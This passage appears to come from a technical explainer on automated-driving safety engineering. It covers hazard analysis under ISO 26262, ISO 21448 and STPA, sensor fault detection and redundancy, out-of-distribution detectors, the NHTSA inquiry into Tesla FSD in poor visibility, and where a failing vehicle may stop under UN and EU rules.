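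The maker therefore needs an acceptance criterion, which defines how much remaining risk is tolerable, and a validation target for checking whether the car meets it. ISO's example of a criterion is one accident per set number of kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. The corresponding target might be an endurance run of a set length with no hazardous behaviour.

For a Level 3 car, Becker and colleagues suggest a formula that includes the human:

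F ≥ P1 × [P2 × P3 + (1 − P2) × P4]

F is the maximum acceptable rate of failures. P1 is the likelihood of meeting a triggering condition that requires the human to take over, and P2 is the probability that the system fails to detect it. P3 is the probability that the human fails to prevent harm when there is no alert, and P4 is the probability that the human fails to prevent it when there is one.

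Suppose glare hides a vehicle once every million kilometres and the system misses the problem 10% of the time. The human fails 90% of the time without an alert and 5% of the time with one. The expression in brackets is then 0.135, which gives one failure about every 7.4 million kilometres. If the maker improves glare detection so that the system misses only 1% of cases, there is one failure about every 17 million kilometres. This tenfold improvement in detection cuts the risk by only a little more than half, because most of the remaining risk comes from people who fail to respond to an alert.

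All of those inputs are invented. Becker and colleagues note that real data for the four probabilities are not readily available, and that the formula treats the probabilities as independent, which they may not be. For example, the same sun can dazzle both the camera and the driver. F is also hard to choose. US drivers have about 43 lane-change crashes per billion miles on highways, but those highways may not match the roads in a particular car's ODD, and police records leave out many minor crashes.

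### What each analysis misses

An engineer who used only ISO 26262 could check every wire, chip and line of code in the motorway car and still miss the low-sun hazard, because the camera would pass every test for faults. In another example, from Becker and colleagues, a car follows the vehicle ahead when lane markings disappear. If that vehicle is swerving, the car may swerve too, even though all its parts are working as designed. The team found this case by going through the categories US officials use to record fatal crashes.

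ISO 21448 has the opposite gap. Its analysis assumes the electronics have no faults, so it would not cover a control unit that loses power and drops out of automated driving without warning. Brewer and colleagues had identified that hazard in their analysis of malfunctions, but Becker and colleagues left it out of their own analysis because it was outside the scope of ISO 21448.

The two analyses otherwise produced similar lists of hazards. Becker and colleagues identified four. Two of these, leaving the lane and interfering with a more important safety system, had already appeared in the earlier study, and the other two concerned lane changes, which that study did not cover. A maker can reasonably draw up one list of hazards for both standards and then investigate two sets of causes.

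### System-theoretic process analysis

Some accidents happen because parts that work correctly interact badly. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts draw the system as a set of controllers, which can include the driver, and list the commands each can give. They ask when it would be dangerous to give a command, withhold it or give it at the wrong time, and then look for what could cause this.

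In the motorway car, one such command is the request for the driver to take over. Becker and colleagues found that a system might delay the request because it predicts that conditions will improve, leaving the driver too little time. It might also hand back control when the time runs out, whether or not the driver is paying attention. In another case, the driver regains control just as a different safety system applies the brakes. No part breaks in these cases, so an analysis that examines each part separately for ways it could break would probably miss them.

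Becker and colleagues found 81 potential triggering events. They used STPA to identify the 22 that involved the driver or the controls, and combined it with a review of known technical limits to find the other 59. This is good evidence that STPA can produce a long and useful list, but weaker evidence that it beats other methods, since no second team analysed the same system without it.

STPA is also laborious. Brewer and colleagues examined each command in every relevant combination of circumstances, then used an algorithm to condense the results. They used 26 prompts for finding causes, compared with 17 in the original method. STPA does not produce an ASIL, so a maker that uses it still has to rate the hazards. ISO 26262 does not recommend one method of finding hazards over another, and Brewer and colleagues used STPA alongside HAZOP and a part-by-part failure analysis.

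### Are the ratings subjective?

Critics object that severity, exposure and controllability ratings are opinions presented as numbers. The ASIL depends on the sum of the three ratings, so a one-class disagreement on one rating can change it by a full level. If two analysts disagree by one class on two ratings, one can arrive at ASIL D and the other at ASIL B, which have very different development costs.

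The Volpe studies partly support the critics. Becker and colleagues used US crash records to judge whether events could cause injury, but they called the assessment crude and relied on their own judgement where the records had no relevant crashes. The records did not help them assess controllability.

Analysts can also lower a rating by describing the situation more narrowly. "Driving on a motorway behind other traffic" has an exposure of 4, but "driving on a motorway behind a van at dusk in light rain" might have an exposure of 2, which would reduce an ASIL D event to ASIL B although the danger to the people in the van is the same. An assessor should be suspicious of a long list of very specific situations with low ratings.

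Defenders can reply that the ratings are less arbitrary than they look. ISO 26262 offers a way to tie severity to a medical injury scale, with an event placed in class 3 if there is more than a 10% chance of injuries in the scale's two most serious grades. Analysts also have to take the worst case for each hazard and record their reasoning, so an assessor can challenge a rating.

For an ADS on a motorway, the reply is fairly convincing. It is hard to dispute that high-speed crashes are severe, that a motorway car often drives on motorways, and that a person who is not driving cannot easily intervene, so reasonable analysts should mostly reach ASIL D for the main hazards. The objection is stronger for driver assistance and low-speed vehicles, where the answers are less obvious.

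Brewer and colleagues rated all five lane-centring hazards ASIL D at Level 3, whereas four of the five were only ASIL B with an attentive driver. When every hazard has the top rating, engineers can't use the ASIL to decide which to work on first. They need other information, such as how little time each fault leaves to respond or how many triggering conditions can cause the same behaviour.

### Current editions

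The second edition of ISO 26262, from December 2018, is still in force, and its hazard analysis is in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018). A third edition is being drafted. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, a 12-week ballot on the draft of that part opened on 14 October 2026 and should close in early January 2027. Ballots on Part 5 (hardware) and Part 10 (general concepts) opened the same day. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that the new edition would not appear before 2027. The draft exempts systems already under development when the new edition is published, so the maker of the motorway car can work to the 2018 edition for now.

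The current edition of ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers all levels of automation, while the 2019 version covered only Levels 1 and 2. Its replacement is at a much earlier stage. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* lists 3 July 2026 as the date when study of a working draft began. The Volpe studies used the older 2011 edition of ISO 26262 and 2019 version of ISO 21448, so a developer who borrows from these studies should check each step against the current standards.

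## Detecting failed sensors and unfamiliar conditions

In the earlier example of a van braking ahead, the motorway car had about two seconds to detect that it had lost its view of the road and start braking. Electronics can report a dead camera within a fraction of a second, but with glare, a dirty lens or a strange object in the lane, the car has to determine from the images whether it can still rely on them.

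### What the rules require

For fully automated vehicles, the European Commission requires that the ADS "shall self-diagnose faults and failures" and evaluate whether it can still perform the whole driving task. Its regulation defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a failure, and a failure as a part ceasing to work as its designers intended. For example, a loose camera connector is a fault that can lead to the loss of the camera's image, which is a failure. Detecting the loose connector before the image is lost gives the car more time to respond.

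UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 motorway systems, also requires continuous self-checks. The copy on MarkLines defines a self-check as a function that "checks for any system failure and for the detection range of the sensing system". The detection range matters because a working camera may detect objects only a short distance away in fog. The manufacturer must declare the range and base the car's maximum speed on it, and the car must adapt its speed to the weather.

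A car's safe speed depends on how far it can see. Suppose the motorway car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s², the hardest braking that Regulation 157 allows before it counts as an emergency manoeuvre. From 100 km/h, the car needs about 91 metres to stop. If fog cuts its view to 60 metres, it has to detect the fog and slow to about 80 km/h or less to be able to stop within the distance it can see.

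Regulation 157 gives the example of a self-check that confirms the system has detected at least one object at or beyond the declared range since the vehicle started. This is useful evidence early in a trip but much weaker an hour later, after lorries have sprayed the sensors with dirty water, so the regulation requires the system to confirm its performance "at all times". If a failure affects the system's ability to meet the regulation, the system must immediately ask the driver to take over.

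UN Regulation 185 refers broadly to "faults, malfunctions, and abnormalities". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a June 2026 amendment that requires the maker to describe how each feature responds to failures, including by fallback, redundancy, diverse systems or the removal of functions. The maker chooses the method of detection. Sidley notes that the draft of the parallel global regulation does not mandate a specific technology, so a car with only cameras could in principle comply if its maker can show that the cameras and their checks are good enough.

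### How a car checks its sensors

The simplest checks are electronic. A camera can attach a counter and a checksum to each image. If the counter stops, the picture has frozen, and if the checksum does not match, the data changed on the way to the computer. At 30 images a second, software that raises an alarm after three missing images reacts in a tenth of a second, during which the motorway car travels less than 3 metres. Waiting for three missing images avoids many needless alarms, because losing a single image is usually harmless.

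Some self-tests interrupt the sensor, so they can run only when the car starts and don't protect against faults that appear later in the trip. For each hazard, engineers must therefore add the time a test takes to find the fault to the time the car takes to respond, and check that the total is shorter than the fault-tolerant time interval.

A plausibility check compares a reading with what is physically possible. At 100 km/h, a road sign should come 2.8 metres closer every tenth of a second. If the camera software reports that the signs ahead are not getting closer while the wheel sensors report 100 km/h, at least one of them is wrong. This check would not detect the lorry hidden by low sun, because an empty lane is plausible.

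Comparing different types of sensor works better in that case. Radar does not depend on sunlight, so it may report a large object 80 metres ahead where the camera software reports an empty lane. The disagreement reveals a problem but not which sensor is right. Radar also picks up bridges and overhead signs, and a car that braked hard for each one would endanger the traffic behind it. Designers need a rule for these conflicts, such as slowing gently until the sensors agree. Aircraft often carry three sensors of the same kind so that two can outvote a faulty one, a method covered later with aircraft certification.

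Dirt, ice and water can block a sensor without damaging it. Camera software can check for patches that stay blurred or unchanged while the rest of the scene moves. Radar software can check for a drop in the echoes it normally receives from the road surface and crash barriers. Both methods require something to detect, so on an empty road at night, a blocked sensor and a clear one may both detect nothing. One cautious response is for the car to keep slowing down the longer it detects nothing at its declared range.

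Many of these checks work only if the software produces a list of objects that engineers can compare with the radar's list. An "end-to-end" system, which uses a single AI model for the whole driving task, may not produce one. In October 2026 Japan proposed that the UN working group consider whether such systems need their own requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's concerns include that it is hard to see how the model makes decisions and hard to find the root cause of an accident. A car with an end-to-end system can still have a separate, simpler detector used only to check the main model, but the maker then has to develop and justify two systems.

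### ISO 26262's hardware targets

No set of self-tests catches every hardware failure. Part 5 of ISO 26262 limits how many a design may miss, using three metrics:

| | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
| Latent-fault metric | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |
| Probability of dangerous hardware failure, per hour | below 10⁻⁷ | below 10⁻⁷ | below 10⁻⁸ |

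Engineers measure failure rates in FIT ("failures in time"), where one FIT is one failure per billion hours. The single-point fault metric is the share of the hardware's total failure rate that cannot violate the safety goal on its own, either because the design tolerates the failure or because a diagnostic catches it:

single-point fault metric = 1 − (rate of uncaught dangerous failures ÷ total failure rate)

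The latent-fault metric covers undetected failures that are harmless alone but can be dangerous when combined with another failure. For example, if the circuit that checks the camera breaks, the car still drives normally, and nobody finds out until the camera also breaks. At ASIL D, these hidden failures may make up at most 10% of the failure rate that remains after excluding uncaught dangerous failures.

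Suppose the motorway car's forward perception hardware has a total failure rate of 500 FIT, and its diagnostics miss 5 FIT of dangerous failures. The single-point fault metric is then 99%, which just meets the ASIL D target. If we ignore combinations of failures, the hourly probability of a dangerous failure is 5 × 10⁻⁹, which is below the limit of 10⁻⁸. If the design used more chips and had a total failure rate of 2,000 FIT, diagnostics of the same quality would miss 20 FIT. The metric would still be 99%, but the hourly probability would be twice the limit.

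At that limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour, a million cars that each drove for 400 hours a year would together have about four dangerous hardware failures a year affecting that safety goal. A design's failure rate is calculated from estimated rates for its individual parts, so it is more useful for comparing designs than for predicting accidents.

The targets cover only random hardware failures, not software errors or glare. Ageing also needs separate attention, and the European Commission requires makers to have processes for managing wear over the system's life, especially in sensors.

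### Why a second sensor may not be enough

A fail-safe design switches a function off when it detects a fault. This is reasonable for a lane-keeping aid, because a driver is already holding the wheel. Switching off an ADS at 100 km/h is itself dangerous, because nobody else is driving. An ADS therefore needs a fail-operational design, which keeps working after a failure, perhaps with reduced performance.

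Regulation 157 requires the system to keep operating after it asks the driver to take over, and normally to wait at least ten seconds before starting its own stopping manoeuvre. Severe failures are an exception, but under the text on MarkLines, a single failed sensor counts as severe only if something else also affects safe operation. In practice, the maker therefore needs to plan for the loss of any one sensor, with enough equipment left to keep driving during the handover and then stop.

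Duplicating a sensor seems to improve reliability greatly. If each of two channels has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and the failures are fully independent, the chance that both fail in that hour is 1 in 100 million.

If 1% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, the chance of a shared failure is 1% of 1 in 10,000, or 1 in a million. Independent double failures add almost nothing to this. The pair is therefore about 100 times more likely to fail than if the channels failed independently.

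| Design | Chance that every channel fails in a given hour |
|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two channels, fully independent | 1 in 100 million |
| Two channels, 1% of failures shared | about 1 in 1 million |
| Three channels, 1% of failures shared by all | about 1 in 1 million |
| Two channels, 0.1% of failures shared | about 1 in 9 million |

Removing most of the shared causes of failure helps much more than adding a third channel with the same weakness, which barely helps. The figures also depend on the car detecting the first failure within the hour. If a broken radar goes undetected for 100 hours of driving, the camera has 100 times as long to fail as well.

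A shared power supply is fairly easy to deal with, because makers can fit separate supplies and test them by disconnecting each one. Shared software is harder to find. Two cameras from different suppliers might use the same code library, or one faulty update might reach both channels. Two neural networks trained on the same images may also fail to recognize the same things, even if separate teams built them.

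Heavy rain can make two sensors unreliable at the same time, even if they share no components. Suppose it falls in 5% of driving hours, and in those hours the camera and the lidar each have a 10% chance of becoming unreliable, compared with 0.01% in other weather. Averaged over the year, each is unreliable in about 0.5% of hours. Both are unreliable in about one hour in 2,000, because almost all the trouble occurs in the same wet hours. Squaring the yearly average would give about one hour in 38,500, because that calculation treats the two sensors' failures as independent.

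Makers should therefore measure how often sensors fail together in each kind of weather, and not just multiply their average failure rates. Combining sensors that use different physical principles, such as a camera and a radar, helps, but earlier examples showed that a wet evening with low sun can still impair both.

A car that has lost its backup may still drive normally, so the loss is easy to ignore. Under guidance on the UN rules, makers may have to report this loss of redundancy to authorities, although delegates were still changing the wording in August 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

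### How software scores unfamiliar inputs

A learned component can fail on an "out-of-distribution" input, which is one unlike anything in its training data. Suppose the motorway car's perception network classifies whatever is ahead as vehicle, pedestrian or empty road, and a sofa is lying in the lane. The network has no category for sofas or for "none of these", so it has to divide a total probability of 100% among its three categories, and it may assign most of that to a wrong one.

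An out-of-distribution detector gives each input a novelty score and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The simplest detector uses the network's own confidence, treating a low top percentage as a sign of novelty. This often fails, because the percentages show only how the categories compare with one another. Consider two images with invented raw scores:

| | Vehicle | Pedestrian | Empty road | Confidence in "vehicle" | Energy |
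|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary van | 5 | 1 | 0 | 97.6% | −5.02 |
| Sofa | 1 | −3 | −4 | 97.6% | −1.02 |

The network is equally confident about both, although the raw scores for the sofa are much lower. The energy score keeps that information:

energy = −ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + e^s₃)

Here s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the raw scores. Higher energy means weaker evidence for all the known categories, so a threshold of −3 would flag the sofa but not the van. In real networks, some unfamiliar objects also produce high raw scores, so the threshold can miss them.

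Other detectors use the network's internal values. Before classifying an image, the network converts it into a long list of numbers that describe its features. Engineers can record the average list for each category in the training data and measure how far a new image's list lies from the nearest average. The usual measure, the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how much each feature normally varies, so a given difference is a stronger warning sign in a feature that normally varies little.

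Engineers can also train an ensemble of several networks on the same task, each from a different starting point, and measure how much their answers differ. The answers should match for a familiar object such as a van and may differ for an unfamiliar one such as a sofa. Running five networks takes about five times as much computing as running one, and all five can make the same mistake.

All of these methods measure novelty rather than danger. They could therefore score an unusual advertisement beside the motorway higher than a van braking hard, although only the van is dangerous. A fear-like signal that summed up danger would need to distinguish it from novelty.

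### How well the detectors work

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis et al., 2021) compared how well detectors mark animals, strange vehicles and other objects missing from standard training data in road photographs. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar pixels, a detector based on class confidence also flagged 72% of the ordinary ones, while the best method flagged 15%. Its developers had trained it with examples of out-of-place objects, so it may be less reliable on objects unlike those examples. Later methods have done considerably better on the same photographs.

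Even a low error rate can produce frequent false alarms, because a car makes so many checks. A detector that examines ten images a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If it wrongly flags 1% of ordinary images, it produces 360 false alarms an hour. Reducing that to about one every 28 hours would require an error rate of one in a million. Engineers can require the alarm to persist over many images, but this helps less than it seems, because consecutive images are nearly identical and tend to produce the same error. Waiting also uses time the car may need for braking.

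Real anomalies are also rare, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one minute of driving in 10,000 contains something truly unfamiliar. A detector that catches 95% of these minutes and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce about 100 false alarms for each real one. A fallback user would soon distrust it. Makers can match the car's reaction to the strength of the evidence, so that a weak alarm makes the car leave a larger gap and only a strong one makes it ask for help.

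In October 2026 the European Commission presented driving research that measured danger directly. The researchers tested simple indicators on SHRP2, a large American collection of driving recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832. A score of 0.883 means the indicator would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

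This is a good result for such simple measures, but it does not give the number of false alarms at a threshold a car could use. The indicators also depend on the software detecting the vehicle ahead. If glare hides a lorry from the camera, the software calculates the distance to whatever is visible beyond the lorry, and the gap appears safe.

Regulators have not decided how much detection is enough. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists papers that China submitted to the UN's group on artificial intelligence in March 2026, including one on evaluating the uncertainty of object detectors and one on quantifying SOTIF risk while a car is driving. For now, a manufacturer must choose its own detection and false-alarm targets and defend them in the safety case.

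### Recognising the edge of the ODD

Leaving the ODD and meeting an unfamiliar input are separate problems. A sofa on a dry motorway is an unfamiliar input, but the motorway car is still within its ODD. Snow takes the car outside its ODD, even if the training data included thousands of snowy images and the network detects every vehicle. A novelty detector might therefore raise no alarm in snow, so the car needs separate checks of its ODD conditions.

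The European Commission lists the conditions that the ADS of a fully automated vehicle must recognise: rain and snow, time of day, light, fog and mist, road and lane markings, the category of road and, where relevant, the geographical area. The ADS can determine some of these from a clock and a map with satellite positioning, but the weather is harder to recognise. To detect snow, the motorway car could combine the outside temperature, the camera's view, stray lidar reflections close to the car and slight wheel slip. Each of these signs can have other causes, but together they are fairly strong evidence of snow.

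The maker also has to turn a word such as "snow" into something the car can measure. A rule of "no snowfall" would force the car to react to a single flake. A better rule might exclude any snow that hides the lane markings or reduces the detection range below 100 metres. Engineers can test such a rule, and an assessor can check whether the car follows it.

Under the Commission's rules, the ADS must also "anticipate exits from the ODD". Regulation 157 is more specific about planned events, such as the end of the motorway. The system must prompt the driver to take over early enough that, if the driver does nothing, the car can stop before the event. At 100 km/h, the car travels 278 metres during the ten-second wait and another 96 while slowing at 4 m/s². The system must therefore identify the end of the motorway at least 374 metres ahead, which is easy with a map but could be difficult with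 a camera.

For an unplanned event, such as roadworks that the map does not show, Regulation 157 requires the system to issue the request as soon as it detects the event. Some weather falls between the two categories. If a forecast or another car reports snow 5 kilometres ahead, the manufacturer can treat it as a planned event, but a car that drives out of a tunnel into a snowstorm has already left its ODD by the time it detects the snow.

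Readings near a boundary can also fluctuate. A satellite position that jumps sideways by 15 metres might place the motorway car on a parallel local road for a second. For automated parking, the European Commission allows a vehicle that "only appears to leave the ODD" to continue immediately once the system confirms that the vehicle is still inside. A motorway system might require several consistent readings before reacting, or use one threshold for leaving the ODD and a stricter one for returning to it. Either method delays the response to a real exit, so the maker has to show that the delay is acceptable at motorway speed.

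### The US investigation of Tesla in reduced visibility

In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) behaves when its cameras have poor visibility. FSD is a Level 2 driver assistance system, so the ADS requirements described above do not apply to it. FOX 29's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026) reports that Tesla requires drivers to stay attentive and intervene when necessary. Even with an attentive driver, FSD's software still has to detect when glare or dust has degraded the cameras' view.

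FSD relies entirely on cameras to perceive the road. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla began moving away from combined cameras and radar in mid-2021 and introduced a "degradation detection system" through a software update. The system has to detect degraded camera visibility using only the cameras themselves.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has defended removing radar by arguing that conflicting data from several sensors creates more risk than a single type of sensor, according to *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-generated article from a Chinese motoring account. The argument has some merit, because a badly designed rule for resolving conflicts can cause false braking or make the car ignore the correct sensor. But without radar, the car has one less way to detect that the camera is wrong.

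NHTSA identified nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. This closely resembles the low-sun hazard in the motorway example.

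Tesla reported the fatal November 2023 crash to NHTSA in June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. In April 2025, Tesla said that a new way of processing camera signals eliminated the problem with glare. When NHTSA published its findings in March 2026, it did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which vehicles had it.

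The findings are strong evidence that detection can fail on public roads in ordinary conditions such as glare. They do not show how often it fails, because NHTSA selected crashes and did not count the times FSD recognised glare and warned the driver in time. The number of crashes is also uncertain, because Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that, in NHTSA's view, could have led to under-reporting.

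On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026), up from about 2.4 million. According to The Truth About Cars' *NHTSA Escalates Investigation into Tesla’s Full Self-Driving-Related Crashes*, the analysis aims to assess the system's ability "to detect degradation and alert the driver with sufficient time to respond".

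In July, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, with answers due by 12 August. *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (快科技, 2026), a Chinese report based on the electric-vehicle site Electrek, describes a request for records related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA is also examining a 2024 change that turned the degradation alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. An engineering analysis is the last stage before the agency either closes an inquiry or seeks a recall. The inquiry appeared to be still open on 5 December 2026, when 试驾备忘录 discussed it as a current investigation and mentioned no recall, but that article is AI-generated and therefore weak evidence.

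## Stopping safely when the system cannot continue

Once the motorway car has detected a problem, it can continue with reduced capability, leave the motorway, stop on the hard shoulder or stop in its lane. If no fallback user takes over, the car must choose and carry out one of these responses itself.

### The available responses

Suppose the car is travelling at 100 km/h in the lane beside the shoulder when its front camera fails, and the next exit is 3 kilometres ahead. The figures below assume that the car needs five seconds to move onto the shoulder and then brakes at 4 m/s².

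| Response | Time and distance | What the car needs | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at a lower speed | Rest of the trip | Enough sensing for the whole driving task at that speed | A second failure |
| Leave at the next exit, at 60 km/h | 3 minutes, 3 km | The same, plus the ability to drive on the slip road | A second failure, or nowhere safe to stop after the exit |
| Stop on the shoulder | About 12 seconds, 235 m | A view beside and behind, and a clear shoulder | People or vehicles already on the shoulder |
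| Stop in lane | About 7 seconds, 96 m | Its position in the lane and a view ahead | Traffic from behind |

After a simple fault such as a loose connector, driving slowly to the exit is likely to be safer than stopping in lane at once. The car depends on its remaining sensors for less time if it stops in lane. In an earlier example, a sensing channel had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour, which is 1 in 200,000 over the three minutes to the exit and about 1 in 5 million over a seven-second stop. But a car standing in a motorway lane stays in danger until someone moves it, and the chance of another vehicle hitting it is probably much higher than 1 in 200,000.

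This reasoning fails if the same cause could disable the other sensors. If dirty spray has blocked the camera, for example, the chance of also losing the lidar within three minutes could be one in a hundred. To choose well, the car needs at least a rough diagnosis of why the camera failed.

The exit also has a drawback for this car, because its ODD covers only motorways and the slip road leads to an ordinary junction. The maker would have to add slip roads and places to stop on them to the ODD, or limit this response to exits with a service area.

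The European Commission accepts temporary restrictions on fully automated vehicles, such as a lower maximum speed, as one way to handle failures and bad weather. If a fault does not significantly reduce performance, the ADS only has to respond safely. If a failure prevents the ADS from performing the driving task, it must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the vehicle to an MRC. Many faults fall between these cases. A car that can drive safely at 60 km/h but no longer at 100 is arguably still performing the whole task, only more slowly. The manufacturer should decide before approval which faults permit this, at what speed and for how long.

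The Commission's rules are stricter at the edge of the ODD, where the ADS must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. A driverless lorry whose ODD excludes snow can't continue to the depot at half speed when it starts snowing, even if its sensors are still working well.

### What the rules require of the stop

UN Regulation 157 requires a Level 3 motorway car to slow down in its lane, aiming for a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s². It may brake harder very briefly, for example to jolt an inattentive driver, or after a severe failure. The hazard lights come on when the manoeuvre starts, and the car must not move off again without manual input. Later amendments allow automated lane changes, which may let a car reach the shoulder.

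The European Commission also aims for a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s², with an exception for severe failures, but it specifies that the vehicle should stop in "the safest possible place taking into account surrounding traffic and road infrastructure". Stopping in the middle lane of a motorway with an empty shoulder would be hard to defend under that wording. The vehicle may leave the MRC only after its self-checks, an onboard operator or a remote operator confirms that the cause is gone.

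In March 2026, the European Commission added that a car using automated valet parking must go directly to an MRC if it recognises that it is being misused or is damaged. A driver may then switch it to manual mode and drive it away. These rules are easier to satisfy in a car park, where all the traffic is slow.

UN Regulation 185 specifies when a vehicle must reach an MRC, but not how it gets there or where it stops. Draft guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, expects the vehicle to be fully stopped with its parking brake on, possibly with hazard lights. Its examples are stopping in lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot. These options differ greatly in danger, but the guidance does not rank them and cannot add obligations.

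China's new standard is more specific about where the vehicle should stop. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the vehicle should aim to stop at the roadside, clear of traffic, but may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe.

Engineers can also use a voluntary standard for the manoeuvre itself. ISO (2024) divides stops into traffic-lane stops and road-shoulder stops and sets out when a vehicle may change from one type to the other. This matters if the motorway car starts towards the shoulder and a broken-down van is already there. The standard does not cover how the car detects the problem that triggers the stop.

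### Seven seconds and 96 metres

At 100 km/h the motorway car is travelling at 27.78 metres per second. If it brakes at a steady 4 m/s², then:

time to stop = 27.78 ÷ 4 = 6.9 seconds

distance to stop = 27.78² ÷ (2 × 4) = 96 metres

Both figures are measured from when the brakes take effect, so they exclude the time needed to detect the fault. They also apply only if the tyres have enough grip. If the car has driven into snow and can brake at only 2.5 m/s², it needs 11 seconds and 154 metres to stop.

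The car still has to steer for those seven seconds. Suppose it is 1.9 metres wide and centred in a 3.6-metre lane, with 85 centimetres on each side. If it can no longer detect the lane and holds a straight course half a degree off, it drifts 84 centimetres in 96 metres, which brings it to the lane marking. On a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, a car that went straight over the same distance would end up more than 4.6 metres off its path, in the next lane or the crash barrier. ISO's standard includes a "straight stop" among its basic manoeuvres, but it is a poor choice on any road that isn't straight.

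The main computer can calculate a stopping path several times a second and store the latest one in a separate controller. If the main computer fails, the controller follows the stored path, using wheel-speed sensors and a gyroscope to estimate the car's position. The error in this estimate can be small over 96 metres. But the stored path does not account for a van ahead that starts braking after the failure, so the car also needs a working forward-facing sensor.

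That sensor should cover the full stopping distance. If it first detects a stationary lorry at 80 metres, the car has to brake at 4.8 m/s² to avoid it, which exceeds the normal limit. The rules permit harder braking in an emergency, but this gives the traffic behind less time to react and can hurt passengers. For vehicles carrying standing or unbelted passengers, the European Commission sets a general limit of 2.4 m/s² in normal driving, though it accepts that an emergency may justify more.

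To stop in its lane, the car therefore needs working brakes, steering, electrical power and speed measurement, an estimate of where the lane goes, and some view of the road ahead. To reach the shoulder, it also needs to detect what is beside and behind it and determine whether the shoulder is clear. A manufacturer that provides backups only for what the car needs to stop in its lane has in effect decided that the car will stop there after a serious failure.

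The danger of stopping in a traffic lane depends on the traffic approaching from behind. A driver travelling at 130 km/h who takes two seconds to realise that the car ahead has stopped, and then brakes at 6 m/s², needs about 181 metres to stop. If a lorry changes lanes and reveals the stopped car when that driver is 150 metres away, the driver cannot stop in time and has to swerve.

The maker has to test these manoeuvres too, but nobody has set a minimum number of tests. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed guidance under which makers would explain their choice and number of scenarios for testing fallback. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the proposal dropped earlier references to statistical methods for choosing a sample size.

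### The dispute over where a vehicle may stop

The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes two meanings of "minimal risk condition" (MRC). An "attainable" MRC is the best state the vehicle can reach given the limits of the automated driving system (ADS), the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. An "expected" MRC is the state it should reach given the limits of the vehicle and the surroundings, but not those of the ADS. A car that stops in the fast lane because its software can do nothing better has reached an attainable MRC, but not an expected one if the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings allowed a safer stop. SAE's J3016 defines the MRC in the attainable sense, but people often use the term in the expected sense, and J3016 sometimes does too.

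Suppose the shoulder is empty and the motorway car's brakes and steering work, but the maker never gave the ADS a way to change lanes without its front camera. The attainable MRC is a stop in lane, while the expected MRC is a stop on the shoulder. A less capable ADS is easier to approve under the attainable reading because it can attain less, whereas the expected reading requires the maker to explain why the car could not do what the road and its own hardware allowed.

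The expected reading would hold an ADS that has just lost most of its sensors to the standard of a healthy system. The ADS may be unable to reach the shoulder safely, so such a rule might encourage a blind lane change. The reading is more useful as a test of the design before approval. An assessor can ask whether a second camera or a rear radar would have made the shoulder reachable, and whether the maker had a good reason to leave it out.

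The European Commission's rules come fairly close to the expected reading. The rule on the "safest possible place" mentions traffic and road infrastructure, and another provision allows for damaged brakes or steering, but neither mentions poor software as an excuse. UN Regulation 185 leaves the question much more open, and during 2026 delegates tried to settle parts of the question through the guidance document.

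In April, SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) objected to draft wording that linked a lower standard for the MRC to the presence of a fallback user. SAE held that every vehicle, with or without a fallback user, must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules after leaving the ODD. This seems right for the motorway car, since the traffic behind it is just as dangerous when someone in the driver's seat has failed to respond.

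SAE was more cautious about treating a bad stopping place as a failure that makers must report. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, SAE argued that the regulation does not define an "unsafe stop location" or require a report when a vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition (MRC) in one or conflicts with other traffic while stopping. SAE's caution is reasonable, because two makers could report very different numbers if each used its own definition. But without a reporting requirement, a stop just beyond a blind bend can count as a successful fallback.

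Four days after SAE's papers, experts recommended deleting an explanation of how vehicles with and without a fallback user might stop differently. They had not fully explored the differences, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and preferred to leave them to the next phase of work rather than speculate.

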